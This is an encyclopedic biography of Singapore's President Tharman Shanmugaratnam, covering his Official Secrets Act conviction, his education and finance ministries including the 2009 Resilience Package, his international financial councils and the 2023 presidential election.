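# Tharman Shanmugaratnam: economist, finance minister and President of Singapore

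## From economist to Deputy Prime Minister, 1957–2023

Tharman Shanmugaratnam (born 25 February 1957) is a Singaporean economist and politician who has been the country's ninth President since September 2023. Before that he spent 22 years in electoral politics, ran the education and finance ministries, and served as Deputy Prime Minister from 2011 to 2019. Singaporeans call him by his given name, Tharman. Shanmugaratnam is his father's name.

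Singapore has a parliamentary government under a Prime Minister, and the People's Action Party (PAP) has governed since 1959. Voters elect most members of Parliament in group representation constituencies (GRCs), districts in which a team of candidates wins or loses all the seats together, so a popular minister can help newcomers on his team get elected. The PAP recruits many of its ministers from the top of the public service, including the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Tharman entered politics from the MAS.

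### Education and early career

Tharman's family is of Sri Lankan Tamil origin, and he attended the Anglo-Chinese School in Singapore. *President Tharman Shanmugaratnam*, the official biography from the Istana (the President's office and residence), lists a bachelor's degree in economics from the London School of Economics, an MPhil in economics from Cambridge and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School. The Kennedy School also gave him its Littauer Fellow award for performance and leadership potential. As a student in Britain in the 1970s, he was a socialist and political activist. His economic views changed over his career, most of which he spent working for the state he had once criticised from the left.

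Tharman began his career as an economist at the Monetary Authority of Singapore. By 1992, aged 35, he was director of its economics department, and in that post he became a defendant in one of Singapore's best-known secrecy trials.

### The Official Secrets Act case

On 29 June 1992 *The Business Times*, Singapore's main financial daily, forecast that the economy had grown by 4.6 to 4.8 per cent in the second quarter. The government already had a "flash estimate" of 4.6 per cent, calculated before the full data were in, but published no figure until August.

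Cheong Yip Seng, then a senior editor at the newspaper's parent company, later described how the leak happened in a memoir quoted in *25 years ago, an OSA case involved future DPM Tharman Shanmugaratnam* (Chan, 2017). Manu Bhaskaran, an economist at the stockbroker Crosby Securities, visited Tharman at the MAS and saw a document containing the estimate. Back at his office, he told a colleague, Raymond Foo, who passed the number to Kenneth James, a reporter at the paper. Seven Internal Security Department officers then went to the office of the paper's editor, Patrick Daniel. In December 1992 prosecutors charged Tharman, Bhaskaran, Foo, James and Daniel.

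The prosecution used section 5 of the Official Secrets Act, a very broad provision based on a British one of 1911. Britain had replaced its own version in 1989 after decades of complaint that it covered any official information, however trivial. A person can break section 5 by communicating protected information without authority, by receiving it, or by behaving in a way that endangers its secrecy. The outcome of Tharman's case depended on the difference between communicating information and endangering its secrecy.

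When the trial opened in October 1993, the prosecution alleged that Tharman had given the estimate to Bhaskaran. Each charge carried up to two years in prison and a fine of S$2,000, according to The Independent's *Singapore tries five for revealing economic facts*. The Attorney-General, Chan Sek Keong, prosecuted in person, which he rarely did in a lower court. He told the judge that a government cannot function unless it can keep sensitive information secret.

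The prosecution's case was weak on intention, because the evidence concerned a sheet of paper on a table during a meeting, and it is hard to call that communicating. The Business Times (1993), whose own editor was on trial, reported that the Attorney-General argued for the first time on 30 November that Tharman had communicated the figure recklessly. Four days later, a ruling by the judge, Richard Magnus, obliged the Attorney-General to explain how he meant to proceed (The Business Times, 1993). On 9 December, Magnus rejected the defence lawyers' arguments and held that all five men had to answer the charges (The Business Times, 1993).

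The case against Tharman narrowed during the trial. He told Mothership (2023), a Singapore news site, that the Attorney-General said in court midway through that the prosecution would continue without the first defendant if the judge found no case against him. The judge later introduced a lesser charge, usually described as negligence. Tharman was acquitted of communicating the figure but convicted on the lesser charge, which he had also contested, spending several days in the witness box.

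Magnus convicted Tharman and the other four on 31 March 1994. The Straits Times (1994) listed a single conviction for Tharman, for endangering the secrecy of the flash estimate, and a fine of S$1,500. The next day's report in The Straits Times shows that the fines applied to each of the 11 charges, so a man with several charges owed more than the S$2,000 that later accounts give for each of the other four. The Attorney-General did not ask for prison.

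*Section 5 of the Official Secrets Act, Bridges and Beyond* (1998), a law journal article, gives the most exact description of the court's decision. The paper on the table was a draft of the MAS monthly report, and because it was a draft, nobody had yet graded it confidential. The Act protects information whether or not an official has marked it confidential, so this did not help the defence. The court accepted that Tharman had not intentionally communicated anything, but convicted him of conducting himself in a way that endangered the secrecy of the information.

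Bhaskaran was convicted of receiving information "communicated to him", although no one had meant to communicate it. The district court allowed this by interpreting the word more broadly in the subsection on receiving than in the one on communicating. Singapore's higher courts later held, in a different case, that communicating requires intention, and the article suggests that a case like Bhaskaran's might now end in acquittal. The argument does not apply to Tharman's conviction, which rested on separate wording.

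Tharman has never accepted the verdict. In the 2023 interview he said the prosecution "got the wrong man". He said it knew a figure had leaked and who had received it, and needed a source to pursue the rest. He also said there was no evidence that anyone had read the number at the meeting. He recalled that the prosecution had brought the actual table into court, seated a witness at one end and put the paper at the other, and that she could not read anything on it.

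He was running for President when he said this, and the older accounts are less favourable to him on the second point. The court found that Bhaskaran had seen the figure. *Singapore Journalists Charged With Violating Secrets Law*, a Los Angeles Times article written while the defence was presenting its case, treated it as undisputed that a brokerage employee saw the data at the central bank. According to the article, the defence argued that he may only have glimpsed it, which would not amount to a leak. Tharman's account and the court's do agree on intent.

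Accounts differ on why the government prosecuted over a growth figure that was a few weeks from release. Cheong raised the matter with Lee Hsien Loong, then a Deputy Prime Minister, and came away thinking that Lee wanted to scare civil servants into being more careful and would be satisfied with a light punishment. Foreign reporters saw the prosecution as a warning to the local press, which had grown a little bolder since Goh Chok Tong succeeded Lee Kuan Yew as Prime Minister in 1990. Cheong said in a speech during the trial that the issue was confidentiality and that the Western press had misread it. The South China Morning Post (1993) reported that the government ordered cuts to the circulation of *The Economist* that year in a dispute over how the magazine handled official replies, including one to its report on this prosecution.

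The conviction hardly affected Tharman's career. The MAS kept him in his post throughout and gave him time off for court, and during the trial he travelled to Pakistan with Lee Kuan Yew to analyse the country's economy. In 1995 he moved to the Administrative Service, the elite tier of the civil service, as a deputy secretary in the education ministry. Two years later he became special assistant to the managing director of the MAS and joined a five-member committee under Lee Hsien Loong that reviewed the financial sector. He then became managing director. He pointed out to Mothership that a government that believed he had leaked secrets would not have asked him to become a minister.

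### Parliament and the education ministry

Tharman resigned from the MAS to stand for the PAP in the general election of November 2001. His five-member team won Jurong GRC with 79.75 per cent of the vote, and he held the seat at the next four elections. He was a junior minister for trade and for education before becoming Minister for Education in August 2003.

Singapore's schools then used examinations to stream pupils in the last years of primary school, and a national test at about age twelve largely determined which secondary school would admit them. The Istana biography describes Tharman's aim as a "broader and more flexible system of meritocracy". He loosened the sorting but did not end it.

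The clearest case was in primary schools, where the weakest pupils had followed a separate track, known as EM3, in every subject. From 2008 the ministry replaced it with subject-based banding, which let a child who struggled with mathematics take that subject at a foundation level and still study English or science at the standard level. From 2004 the Direct School Admission scheme also let secondary schools offer some places before the national test, based on talent in sport, the arts or a particular subject. A parallel programme, planned before he took over, allowed strong pupils to skip the examination at sixteen and go straight to the one at eighteen.

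Each change gave some students more routes through school. But early admission based on talent also rewards families who can pay to develop it, and critics of the scheme have complained of this ever since. Secondary streaming continued for many years after he left the ministry.

### The finance ministry and the 2009 budget

Tharman became Minister for Finance on 1 December 2007 and remained Minister for Education for another four months. Within a year, the global financial crisis had pushed Singapore, whose economy depends on trade, into recession. The government brought its 2009 budget forward by a month, to January.

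That budget centred on a S$20.5 billion Resilience Package. The Online Citizen's *Budget for FY2009 Key Budget Initiatives* lists S$5.1 billion for preserving jobs and S$5.8 billion for getting banks to lend. The remaining S$9.6 billion covered help for businesses and households, and public construction.

The Ministry of Finance's *Keeping Jobs, Building for the Future* (2009) put the overall deficit at S$8.7 billion, or 3.5 per cent of GDP. That figure counts part of the investment income from the state's savings as revenue and payments into endowment funds as spending. Excluding both, the deficit was S$14.9 billion, or 6 per cent of GDP, which is a better measure of how much money the budget put into the economy that year. The Civil Service College's *The 2009 Budget and the Ministry of Finance's Approach to Countercyclical Economic Strategy* called a deficit of that size unprecedented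 since independence.

The most unusual measure was the Jobs Credit, a wage subsidy for employers. For every employee on whom a firm made contributions to the Central Provident Fund, the compulsory savings scheme for citizens and permanent residents, the government paid the firm 12 per cent of the first S$2,500 of monthly wages, up to S$300 a month. The cap favoured lower-paid labour, since the grant covered 12 per cent of a monthly wage of S$1,500 but only 3 per cent of one of S$10,000. The tax authority, IRAS (2009), announced that the first of four quarterly payments would send S$920 million to 100,000 employers of some 1.3 million local workers.

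Employers did not have to show that a job was in danger. This made the scheme quick to run, but much of the money went to firms that would have kept their staff anyway. The amount is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what those firms would have done without the scheme.

To pay for this, Tharman turned to the past reserves, the savings that earlier governments built up. A Singapore government may spend the surpluses of its own term as it likes, but when a new term begins, whatever is left becomes part of the past reserves, and the Cabinet cannot draw on them unless the President agrees. This rule is meant to stop a spendthrift government from emptying the treasury to win votes. No government had asked to use the past reserves before. In January 2009, President S. R. Nathan gave in-principle approval for a draw of S$4.9 billion, covering the S$4.5 billion Jobs Credit and a scheme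 in which the state shared the risk of bank loans to businesses.

Some later accounts confuse the sum approved with the sum used. The Malaysian Insight, reporting on the second draw in 2020, gave the approved S$4.9 billion as the amount taken in 2009. The government took about S$4 billion and put it back in 2011. The first Jobs Credit payment, of S$920 million, had already suggested that the government would use less than the approved sum, since four such instalments come to less than S$3.7 billion.

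NTUC (2009), the national trade union federation, welcomed the use of the reserves as "bold and decisive". In her speech *Debate on Annual Budget 2009*, the member of Parliament Denise Phua (2009) reported that business people and residents had reacted very favourably, but she also stressed the need to assess and recalibrate the measures. In his reply on 5 February, *Budget Debate Round-Up Speech 2009*, Tharman (2009) grouped the challenges into three questions: whether the package was the right size, whether its measures would work, and whether the government should be using past reserves at all.

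Bank analysts had more doubts about the size. A US embassy cable, WikiLeaks' *cable 09SINGAPORE80* (2009), collected their views. One at Standard Chartered thought the budget would help Singapore cope with the recession but not end it. JP Morgan found it very expansionary by Singapore's standards but modest beside the packages of China, India and Vietnam. The bank also cut its growth forecast for the year from minus 2 to minus 4 per cent. The slump was much milder than that, and in 2010 the economy grew by more than 14 per cent. World trade recovered at the same time, so the rebound is weak evidence for the budget's effect. The modest final cost to the reserves is perhaps a better argument in Tharman's favour.

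The 2009 package also helped low-paid workers directly, with a special payment on top of Workfare, a state supplement to the incomes of older workers on low wages. Tharman had announced Workfare as second minister for finance, and it had run since 2007. Neither measure required employers to pay more, and Singapore had no general minimum wage. Critics who thought the lowest wages were too low saw the taxpayer-funded supplement as a late measure that treated the symptom. The government sought instead to raise workers' productivity. The PAP's own review of its budgets describes a 2010 commitment of S$1.1 billion a year for five years to move the economy towards better jobs and higher incomes.

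### Deputy Prime Minister and Senior Minister

After the 2011 election, Tharman became Deputy Prime Minister and remained finance minister. For a little over a year he was also Minister for Manpower. Several sources list him as Coordinating Minister for Economic and Social Policies from 2011, but the Istana record dates that post from 2015, when he gave up the finance ministry. He had been finance minister for just under eight years; counts of nine years include his earlier period as second minister for finance.

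| Office | Years |
|---|---|
| Minister for Education | 2003–2008 |
| Minister for Finance | 2007–2015 |
| Deputy Prime Minister | 2011–2019 |
| Minister for Manpower | 2011–2012 |
| Chairman of the MAS | 2011–2023 |
| Coordinating Minister for Economic and Social Policies | 2015–2019 |
| Senior Minister | 2019–2023 |

From 2011 to 2015 Tharman both wrote the national budget and chaired the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). He also chaired the investment strategies committee of GIC, the sovereign wealth fund that manages much of the country's reserves, until 2023. Many countries keep the finance ministry and the central bank apart so that a minister cannot influence monetary policy, but Singapore has long had a senior politician chair MAS. Goh Chok Tong held the post before Tharman, and Lawrence Wong, now Prime Minister, took it after him.

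Much of his domestic work in these years concerned training. From 2011 to 2016 he chaired councils of government, employers and unions that tried to raise productivity industry by industry. SkillsFuture, the national programme for adult training and lifelong learning, grew out of the same concern and began in 2014 under his leadership. Its best-known part is a credit that, from January 2016, gave every citizen aged 25 or over S$500 to spend on approved courses, on top of existing subsidies. Older schemes worked mainly through companies, but workers control this credit themselves and can train for a different trade without their employer's approval. That freedom is a weakness if the aim is higher pay, because a course someone picks out of interest may not raise their wages. Enrolment figures are therefore a poor measure of success, and a fair test would compare the later earnings of people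 who trained with those of similar people who did not.

In May 2019 Tharman and Teo Chee Hean stepped down as Deputy Prime Ministers and became Senior Ministers, a title Singapore gives to experienced figures who stay in the Cabinet as advisers. Tharman continued to coordinate social policy. During the COVID-19 pandemic he also chaired the National Jobs Council, which oversaw efforts from 2020 to 2022 to get people back into work. By then he had a second career on international financial councils. At the 2020 election his team held Jurong GRC with 74.62 per cent of the vote. In July 2023 he left the party and all his government posts to run for President.

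## International councils on finance and development, 2011–2024

The international bodies that Tharman led could not give orders to governments or banks. Their proposals went ahead only if finance ministers, or the largest shareholders of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, chose to act on them and fund them. He did most of this work while serving as a minister in Singapore and continued some of it as President.

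| Body | Who set it up or appoints it | Tharman's post |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC) | IMF member countries | Chair, 2011–2014 |
| Group of Thirty (G30) | Private; chooses its own members | Chair from 2017; chair of trustees from 2023 |
| G20 Eminent Persons Group | G20 finance ministers and central bank governors | Chair, 2017–2018 |
| Advisory board, UN Human Development Report | UN Development Programme | Co-chair, 2019–2024 |
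| G20 panel on pandemic financing | G20 | Co-chair, 2021 |
| Global Commission on the Economics of Water | Government of the Netherlands | Co-chair, 2022–2024 |
| High-Level Advisory Council on Jobs | World Bank Group | Co-chair from 2024 |

### The IMF's ministerial committee

In March 2011, the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC) chose Tharman as its first Asian chair. He replaced Youssef Boutros-Ghali, Egypt's former finance minister, who had resigned. The IMF (2011) announced a term of up to three years, but according to the Istana he stayed for four. The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the committee advises it on policy. The committee's 24 members are finance ministers and central bank governors, each representing one large country or a group of smaller ones, and they meet twice a year.

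Two months later the IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, resigned. Europeans had always held that job, under an informal bargain that gave Americans the presidency of the World Bank. Tharman called for an "open, transparent and merit-based" choice in his *Statement by Mr Tharman Shanmugaratnam* (2011). The Fund's board chose Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, over Agustín Carstens, the governor of Mexico's central bank. In *Statement from Mr. Tharman Shanmugaratnam* (2011) he congratulated her and said they agreed that the Fund's governance needed further reform.

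Member countries had agreed to that reform in 2010. It would double their quotas, the permanent contributions that also determine voting power, and shift votes towards emerging economies. It needed the approval of the US Congress, which did not give it until December 2015, after Tharman had stepped down as chair.

Temporary funding was easier to raise. In 2012, during the euro crisis, the IMFC and the G20, a forum of the largest economies, jointly called for loans to the Fund. Countries pledged US$450 billion, according to *Making the Global Financial System Work for All* (2018), a report by the G20 Eminent Persons Group, which Tharman later led. The United States did not contribute.

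The committee also pressed the Fund to look for risks earlier. Its spring 2011 meeting, Tharman's first as chairman, focused on monitoring member economies, according to *New Emphasis on IMF's Global Monitoring Role*. In 2012 the Fund's board widened that monitoring to cover the harm one country's policies can do to others, but it gave staff no power to make a country change its policies.

### The Group of Thirty

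The G30 is a private council of senior central bankers, financiers and academic economists, founded in 1978. It has no official power, and its influence comes from its members' standing and the reports they publish. Tharman became chairman in January 2017, succeeding Jean-Claude Trichet, a former president of the European Central Bank (ECB). In January 2023 he became chairman of its Board of Trustees, a post he kept as President.

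In July 2021, while Tharman was chairman of the G30, a working group under Timothy Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, proposed ways to keep the market in US government debt from freezing, as it nearly had in March 2020. It recommended that the Federal Reserve stand ready to lend cash against Treasury bonds and that more trades go through a central clearing house, which guarantees both sides. The Federal Reserve announced such a lending facility that same month, and the US securities regulator adopted a central clearing rule in December 2023. Federal Reserve officials had been discussing a facility since 2019, so the G30 probably strengthened support for the idea rather than originating it.

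Critics object that the G30 brings regulators too close to the banks they regulate. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the membership of Mario Draghi, then president of the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks. In January 2018 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, recommended that Draghi suspend his membership, because private meetings with bankers could damage public confidence in the ECB's independence. The ECB refused.

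The Group of Thirty (G30) denies that it lobbies. Its *Tharman Shanmugaratnam* describes it as an "independent global council", and the group says its members exchange views as individuals. This answers the charge of lobbying better than the charge of privileged access. In 2018 Jacob Frenkel chaired both the G30's trustees and JP Morgan Chase International, while Tharman chaired both the G30 and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises JP Morgan's business in Singapore. This does not show that a regulator did a bank a favour, but few consumer groups or small banks could expect regular private discussions with the same officials.

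### The G20 Eminent Persons Group

The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the Eminent Persons Group in April 2017 to recommend reforms to the IMF, the World Bank and the regional development banks. Its 16 members included Jean-Claude Trichet, Jacob Frenkel, the economists Nicholas Stern and John Taylor, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, and Zhu Min, a former deputy head of the IMF. The group held eight full meetings over 15 months and presented 22 proposals in Bali on 11 October 2018. Its mandate excluded the two most contentious subjects, how much capital the institutions should have and how countries should divide the shares.

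The G20 Eminent Persons Group began its diagnosis with the spread of economic power. A few governments had designed the IMF and the World Bank in the 1940s, but by 2018 many more countries, regional banks and private investors were making the important decisions. The group's *Overview* says, "There is no single conductor." Development needs were also growing. Developing countries were short of well over US$1 trillion a year for infrastructure, several were too indebted to borrow it, and Africa's working-age population was on course to grow by 334 million by 2030. The group concluded that the world did not need new institutions, but that the existing ones had to work "as a system".

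#### Development banks and the G20

Each development bank has its own procedures, standards and financial buffers. The group wanted the banks to agree on common standards, share risks and divide the work according to what each did best. A G20-led committee, with members from outside the G20, would oversee the change for three years and then hand over to the heads of the institutions.

Soon after the report's publication, the Center for Global Development's *The EPG's Call to Action* described the changes as "evolutionary, not revolutionary", but said they could do substantial good if governments carried them out in full. Its main concern was that the group had left the work to officials with a stake in the current system. It also criticized the report for avoiding the question of where the extra money for global problems would come from. This was partly because the group's mandate did not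 allow it to make specific proposals on capital.

The idea that the banks should work as a system slowly entered official policy. India's G20 presidency commissioned another expert group in 2023, with Tharman among its members. According to the Center for Global Development, that group called for three times as much lending by 2030 and five times as much private capital. In 2024, G20 leaders endorsed a roadmap that included working "as a system". That October, the Independent Expert Group (2024) still graded the reforms "incomplete" and told shareholders to be bolder. "Expanding mandates with insufficient financial resources will not work effectively," it wrote, in a passage that Business Standard quoted. The Center for Global Development had pointed to much the same gap between mandates and resources six years earlier.

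The 2018 group had argued that regulators and rating agencies treated development banks too much like commercial banks, even though borrowers rarely default on development banks. It suggested asking the Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, for capital rules tailored to them. The G20 instead commissioned an independent review in 2021, which identified ways for the banks to lend more from their existing capital. The *Chair's Summary* (2025) from South Africa's G20 Presidency shows that the banks were still carrying out those reforms in October 2025.

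The G20 largely ignored the G20 Eminent Persons Group's advice to meet less often. The group's *The G20 and the IFIs* reported that G20 working groups and task forces held 50 meetings in 2016, up from three in 2009. The group wanted finance ministers to meet once or twice a year in normal times, but their October 2025 meeting was the fourth under that year's presidency.

#### Country platforms

A country platform is a standing arrangement through which a government coordinates everyone who finances its development. The government sets the priorities, while development banks, donor governments, UN agencies and private investors share information about their plans and follow the same core standards on matters such as debt, procurement and corruption. An investor can then work with several partners without learning new rules each time. The G20 Eminent Persons Group's *Achieving Greater Development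 Impact* said that the government must stay free to choose its partners, and that openness was needed to keep lenders from competing through subsidies or lower standards.

ODI, a London think tank, pointed out that donors had tried similar platforms and common standards since the 1990s, with mixed results. In a note for a G20 workshop in February 2019, Mark Plant of the Center for Global Development asked how anyone would measure success other than by counting meetings. He also doubted that shareholder pressure would change how the banks' staff behaved in the field if donor governments wanted different things.

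This proposal nevertheless spread the furthest. The G20 endorsed a framework for platforms in 2020, according to E3G's *Country Platforms for Climate Safety and Sustainable Development*. From 2021 rich countries used the model for Just Energy Transition Partnerships, packages of finance to help South Africa, Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal move to cleaner energy. *Platforms that Perform* (Latortue and Goodman, 2025) dates the prominence of the current generation of platforms to the 2018 report.

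Researchers interviewed more than 50 officials, funders and others involved, and found that many platforms had trouble turning announcements into projects. Indonesia's partnership produced an investment plan that did not match the state electricity company's own plan, and Indonesian officials came to treat its targets as aspirations. Some people close to the South African partnership blamed its delays on the rush to announce it at the 2021 UN climate summit, before the policy work was done. In Egypt, most of the large donor money came from the United States and Germany, which negotiated separately. The group had warned in 2018 that platforms would work only if governments owned them, so these cases are stronger evidence against the way donors used the idea than against the idea itself, though they do support Plant's doubts about coordination.

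#### Public money and private investors

The group wanted development banks to lend less of their own money and use more of it to make projects safe enough for private investors. For example, a bank could assemble US$100 million of infrastructure loans and put US$10 million of its own money at risk to cover the first losses. Private investors who fund the rest would lose money only if losses exceeded that amount, so they could accept a lower return, and the borrowing country should pay less interest.

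Some investors would have come without the guarantee, and in those cases the public takes on risk for little benefit. The group recognised this weakness and asked the banks to show that their help made a difference. It also noted that such deals had mostly gone to middle-income countries and wanted more in the poorest ones, where investors have the most reason to stay away.

The group proposed pooling loans from many development banks and selling shares in the pool to pension funds and insurers, which prefer large, simple investments. It thought the banks could start with their US$200–300 billion of loans to non-government borrowers. Progress has been small by comparison. The World Bank's private-sector arm sold its first such securities in September 2025, for US$510 million. The World Bank Group did bring its guarantees together in 2024 under MIGA, its political-risk insurer. The 2018 report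 had wanted MIGA to serve all the development banks.

#### The safety net

A country that suddenly loses foreign capital can use its own reserves, borrow from a regional fund or another central bank, or go to the IMF. The group found this safety net patchy and unpredictable. In the 2008 crisis the US Federal Reserve supplied around US$500 billion through currency swaps with selected central banks, but most emerging economies did not benefit directly. Countries that cannot count on help tend to build up reserves, which ties up money they could invest.

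The remedy was a standing IMF facility that would give well-run countries quick, short-term loans during a global shock. A 2017 version had broad support on the Fund's board but missed the required 85 per cent majority. The pandemic brought enough support, and the IMF created the Short-term Liquidity Line in April 2020 (IMF, 2020). Directors worried about its novelty and its cost to the Fund's resources, so they limited it to seven years. To reduce the stigma of asking the IMF for help, the board could approve a credit line before a country committed to taking it.

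Chile was the only country to obtain a line from the facility, for US$3.5 billion in May 2022. It never drew on the line and left after three months, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Other Liquidity*. The IMF's *The 2025 Review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025) attributes the low demand mainly to the entry test, which was as strict as the one for the older Flexible Credit Line. The older line offers more money for longer and covers more kinds of trouble, so few governments that could get it had a reason to choose the new one. IMF staff considered extending the facility to October 2028, but directors gave the extension too little support, and the IMF (2025) announced that the facility would end in April 2027.

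The IMF adopted the proposal and then let it lapse. Tharman's group deserves only a small part of the credit or blame, because IMF staff had been working towards such a facility since 2011. The group offered no settled plan for a much larger crisis, as views differed too widely on how to raise the money.

### Pandemics, inequality, water and jobs

In 2021 Tharman co-chaired a G20 panel on paying for pandemic preparedness with Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, who had served on the Eminent Persons Group. The panel asked for at least US$15 billion a year in additional international funding. Two-thirds of it would go through a new fund at the World Bank, with governments contributing agreed shares. The Pandemic Fund opened in 2022, and the *G20@20 Review* (2025) from South Africa's G20 Presidency counts its launch among the G20's milestones. But contributions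 are voluntary, and the fund raised about US$2 billion in its first two years, compared with the US$10 billion a year the panel had wanted.

The panel kept much of the 2018 approach by recommending early spending on a danger that countries share, with the money sent through existing institutions. It differed by stating how much its plan would cost and by asking for a new fund and a new board of ministers to oversee the spending, but governments cut back these additions.

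The advisory board of the UN's Human Development Report had a more modest role, because UN staff write the report and the board only comments on drafts. Tharman co-chaired it for four editions, each with a different co-chair: the economists Thomas Piketty, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, and the sociologist Michèle Lamont. The edition he advised on with Stiglitz proposed a separate stream of finance for global public goods, such as a stable climate, alongside aid to poor countries. This proposal resembles the thinking of his G20 panels, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from him.

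The water commission published its final report in October 2024. Its other chairs were Okonjo-Iweala, the economist Mariana Mazzucato and the climate scientist Johan Rockström. The four chairs argued that countries depend on one another for rain as well as for rivers, because moisture from forests and soils in one country falls as rain in another. They warned that the water crisis could put more than half of the world's food production at risk by 2050. Their remedies included higher prices for wasteful users, an end to harmful subsidies and "Just Water Partnerships", which apply the country-platform model to water. The Istana credits the commission's early recommendations with helping to shape the UN Water Conference of March 2023, which ended with hundreds of voluntary commitments but no binding agreement.

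The World Bank Group created its jobs council in July 2024, according to the World Bank's *Tharman Shanmugaratnam*, and Tharman co-chairs it with Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile. The Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in developing countries to reach working age over a decade in which those economies will create about 420 million jobs. The difference of nearly 800 million overstates likely unemployment, since some of these young people will still be studying or caring for families, and many others will find informal work. Even so, the gap is much too large for aid budgets to fill. The Bank's plan again relies on private investment, with public money going to infrastructure, training and guarantees.

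## The 2023 election and the powers of the presidency

Tharman left the Cabinet to run for President, an office with higher standing but much less power. Voters elect the President of Singapore, a non-partisan head of state, for a six-year term, with no limit on re-election. The President can veto appointments to key public posts and draws on past reserves, but must follow the Cabinet's advice on almost everything else.

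### How the office works

Until 1991 Parliament chose the President, whose duties were largely ceremonial. In 1984 Lee Kuan Yew proposed an elected President to guard the past reserves. In *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the Debate on the Motion*, his son Lee Hsien Loong, Prime Minister from 2004 to 2024, recounted the reasoning that a President with a mandate from the people would have the authority to stop a spendthrift government. The PAP had lost a by-election in 1981, its first defeat since the 1960s. The Workers' Party, the main opposition party, came to see the plan as a trap for any government that might replace the PAP.

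Government loans and guarantees require the President's consent, as does any budget likely to draw on past reserves, including those of major state bodies. The President can also refuse to appoint or dismiss the Chief Justice, the Attorney-General, the Chief of Defence Force and other senior officials, and can let the anti-corruption bureau investigate someone even if the Prime Minister objects.

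Before using the financial veto, the President must consult an eight-member Council of Presidential Advisers. Parliament can override the veto only if the council disagreed with it, and doing so takes a two-thirds majority, which the PAP has held since independence. A President who objects without the council's support can therefore delay and embarrass the government but probably not stop it.

Successive governments have often changed these rules, and *Under Lock and Key* (Yvonne Lee, 2007) called the presidency one of the country's most heavily amended institutions. Parliament amended the rules again in February 2025, and *Second Reading of the Constitution of the Republic of Singapore (Amendment) Bill* (Sun, 2025) linked the change to a new law on racial harmony. The Workers' Party opposed it, fearing that the presidency would become an arena for racial disputes. The party has opposed the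 elected presidency since 1988, mainly because a newly elected government could be unable to use the reserves or make key appointments. The Workers' Party (2016) also argued that the office's two roles conflict. A President who blocks a budget has taken a side in a political fight, which is awkward for someone supposed to unite the country.

S. Jayakumar, who was law minister when Parliament created the elected presidency, told Zaidi that the office had reinforced fiscal discipline (*Guarding Singapore's Reserves*, 2026). This is hard to verify because presidents have agreed to every publicly requested draw on the reserves, so any restraint would have to come from ministers choosing not to ask.

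### Who may stand

A candidate must be a citizen, be at least 45 and not belong to a political party on nomination day. Candidates from public office qualify automatically if they have spent three years in a listed post, such as minister, Chief Justice or permanent secretary, or as chief executive of a major state body. Candidates from business qualify if they have spent three years running a profitable company with at least S$500 million in shareholders' equity. A committee can also approve people whose experience it considers comparable.

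These rules favour people who have already held high office in government or run a very large company. Tharman qualified easily as a former minister. The entrepreneur George Goh cited five companies whose combined equity he said was large enough, but the committee refused to add them together and found him ineligible.

### The campaign and the vote

Tharman announced on 8 June 2023 that he would run, and on 7 July he resigned from the PAP and all his government posts. He launched his campaign on 26 July with the slogan "Respect for All", by which he meant respect between people of different ethnic groups, kinds of work and political views. He applied for his certificate of eligibility on 7 August and received it on 18 August.

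The committee approved two other candidates. Ng Kok Song had been chief investment officer of GIC, the sovereign wealth fund. Tan Kin Lian, a former chief executive of the insurer NTUC Income, had come last in the 2011 presidential election. The Elections Department thought outdoor rallies unsuited to a unifying office and provided no sites for them, so the candidates relied on broadcasts, indoor meetings and walks through neighbourhoods.

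Singaporeans voted on 1 September, and turnout was 93.4 per cent.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tharman Shanmugaratnam | 1,749,261 | 70.41% |
| Ng Kok Song | 390,636 | 15.72% |
| Tan Kin Lian | 344,584 | 13.87% |

It was the largest winning margin in any contested presidential election. Tharman took office on 14 September.

### Could a former minister check the government?

Tharman had left the PAP less than seven weeks before nomination day. As President he would guard the reserves against former colleagues, under budget rules he had operated as finance minister. Ng presented himself as the only candidate who had never belonged to a party. Several opposition politicians backed Tan, although he had been a PAP member for three decades until 2008. Ng had spent most of his career at the MAS and GIC, so none of the three was a complete outsider.

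Tharman replied that independence of mind counted, not past membership. His expertise was also an advantage. The Online Citizen (2023) reported that Ng stressed his own 45 years of work on the reserves but accepted that Tharman understood them. Ng doubted that Tan and Goh did, and both men rejected this. A President who has written budgets is better placed to notice when a government has disguised a draw on the reserves, but may also be more inclined to accept the government's reasoning.

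The best precedent is Ong Teng Cheong, who went straight from PAP Deputy Prime Minister to the presidency in 1993. He clashed with the government over the extent of his financial powers and how much information he could have about the reserves. His term shows that a former minister can be a stubborn guardian of the reserves. It also shows how little leverage the office has, since the government settled much of the argument with a white paper setting out its own principles, and Ong served only one term.

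The size of Tharman's victory does not show whether his voters thought him independent of the government. Some may have, while others may have wanted someone close to it.

### Ethnicity and reserved elections

Tharman was the first non-Chinese candidate to win a contested presidential election. S. R. Nathan, also of Indian descent, and Halimah Yacob, who is Malay, had both taken office without a vote because no one else qualified.

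Halimah's election was the first under a rule that Parliament adopted in 2016. If no one from a community has been President in the last five terms, only members of that community may stand in the next election. Teo (2016), in *Wrap-up Speech by DPM Teo Chee Hean at 2nd Reading*, defended the change as part of ensuring multiracial representation. The government counted the terms from Wee Kim Wee, who was chosen by Parliament but was the first President to exercise the new powers, rather than from Ong, the first elected by voters. Starting with Wee made 2017 a reserved election. Tan Cheng Bock, who had narrowly lost in 2011 and wanted to run again, challenged the count in court and failed.

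Critics of the rule saw the 2023 result as evidence that Singapore did not need it. About three-quarters of citizens are Chinese. Even if every non-Chinese voter chose Tharman, roughly 60 per cent of Chinese voters must also have chosen him over his two Chinese opponents. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese voters will not elect a minority President.

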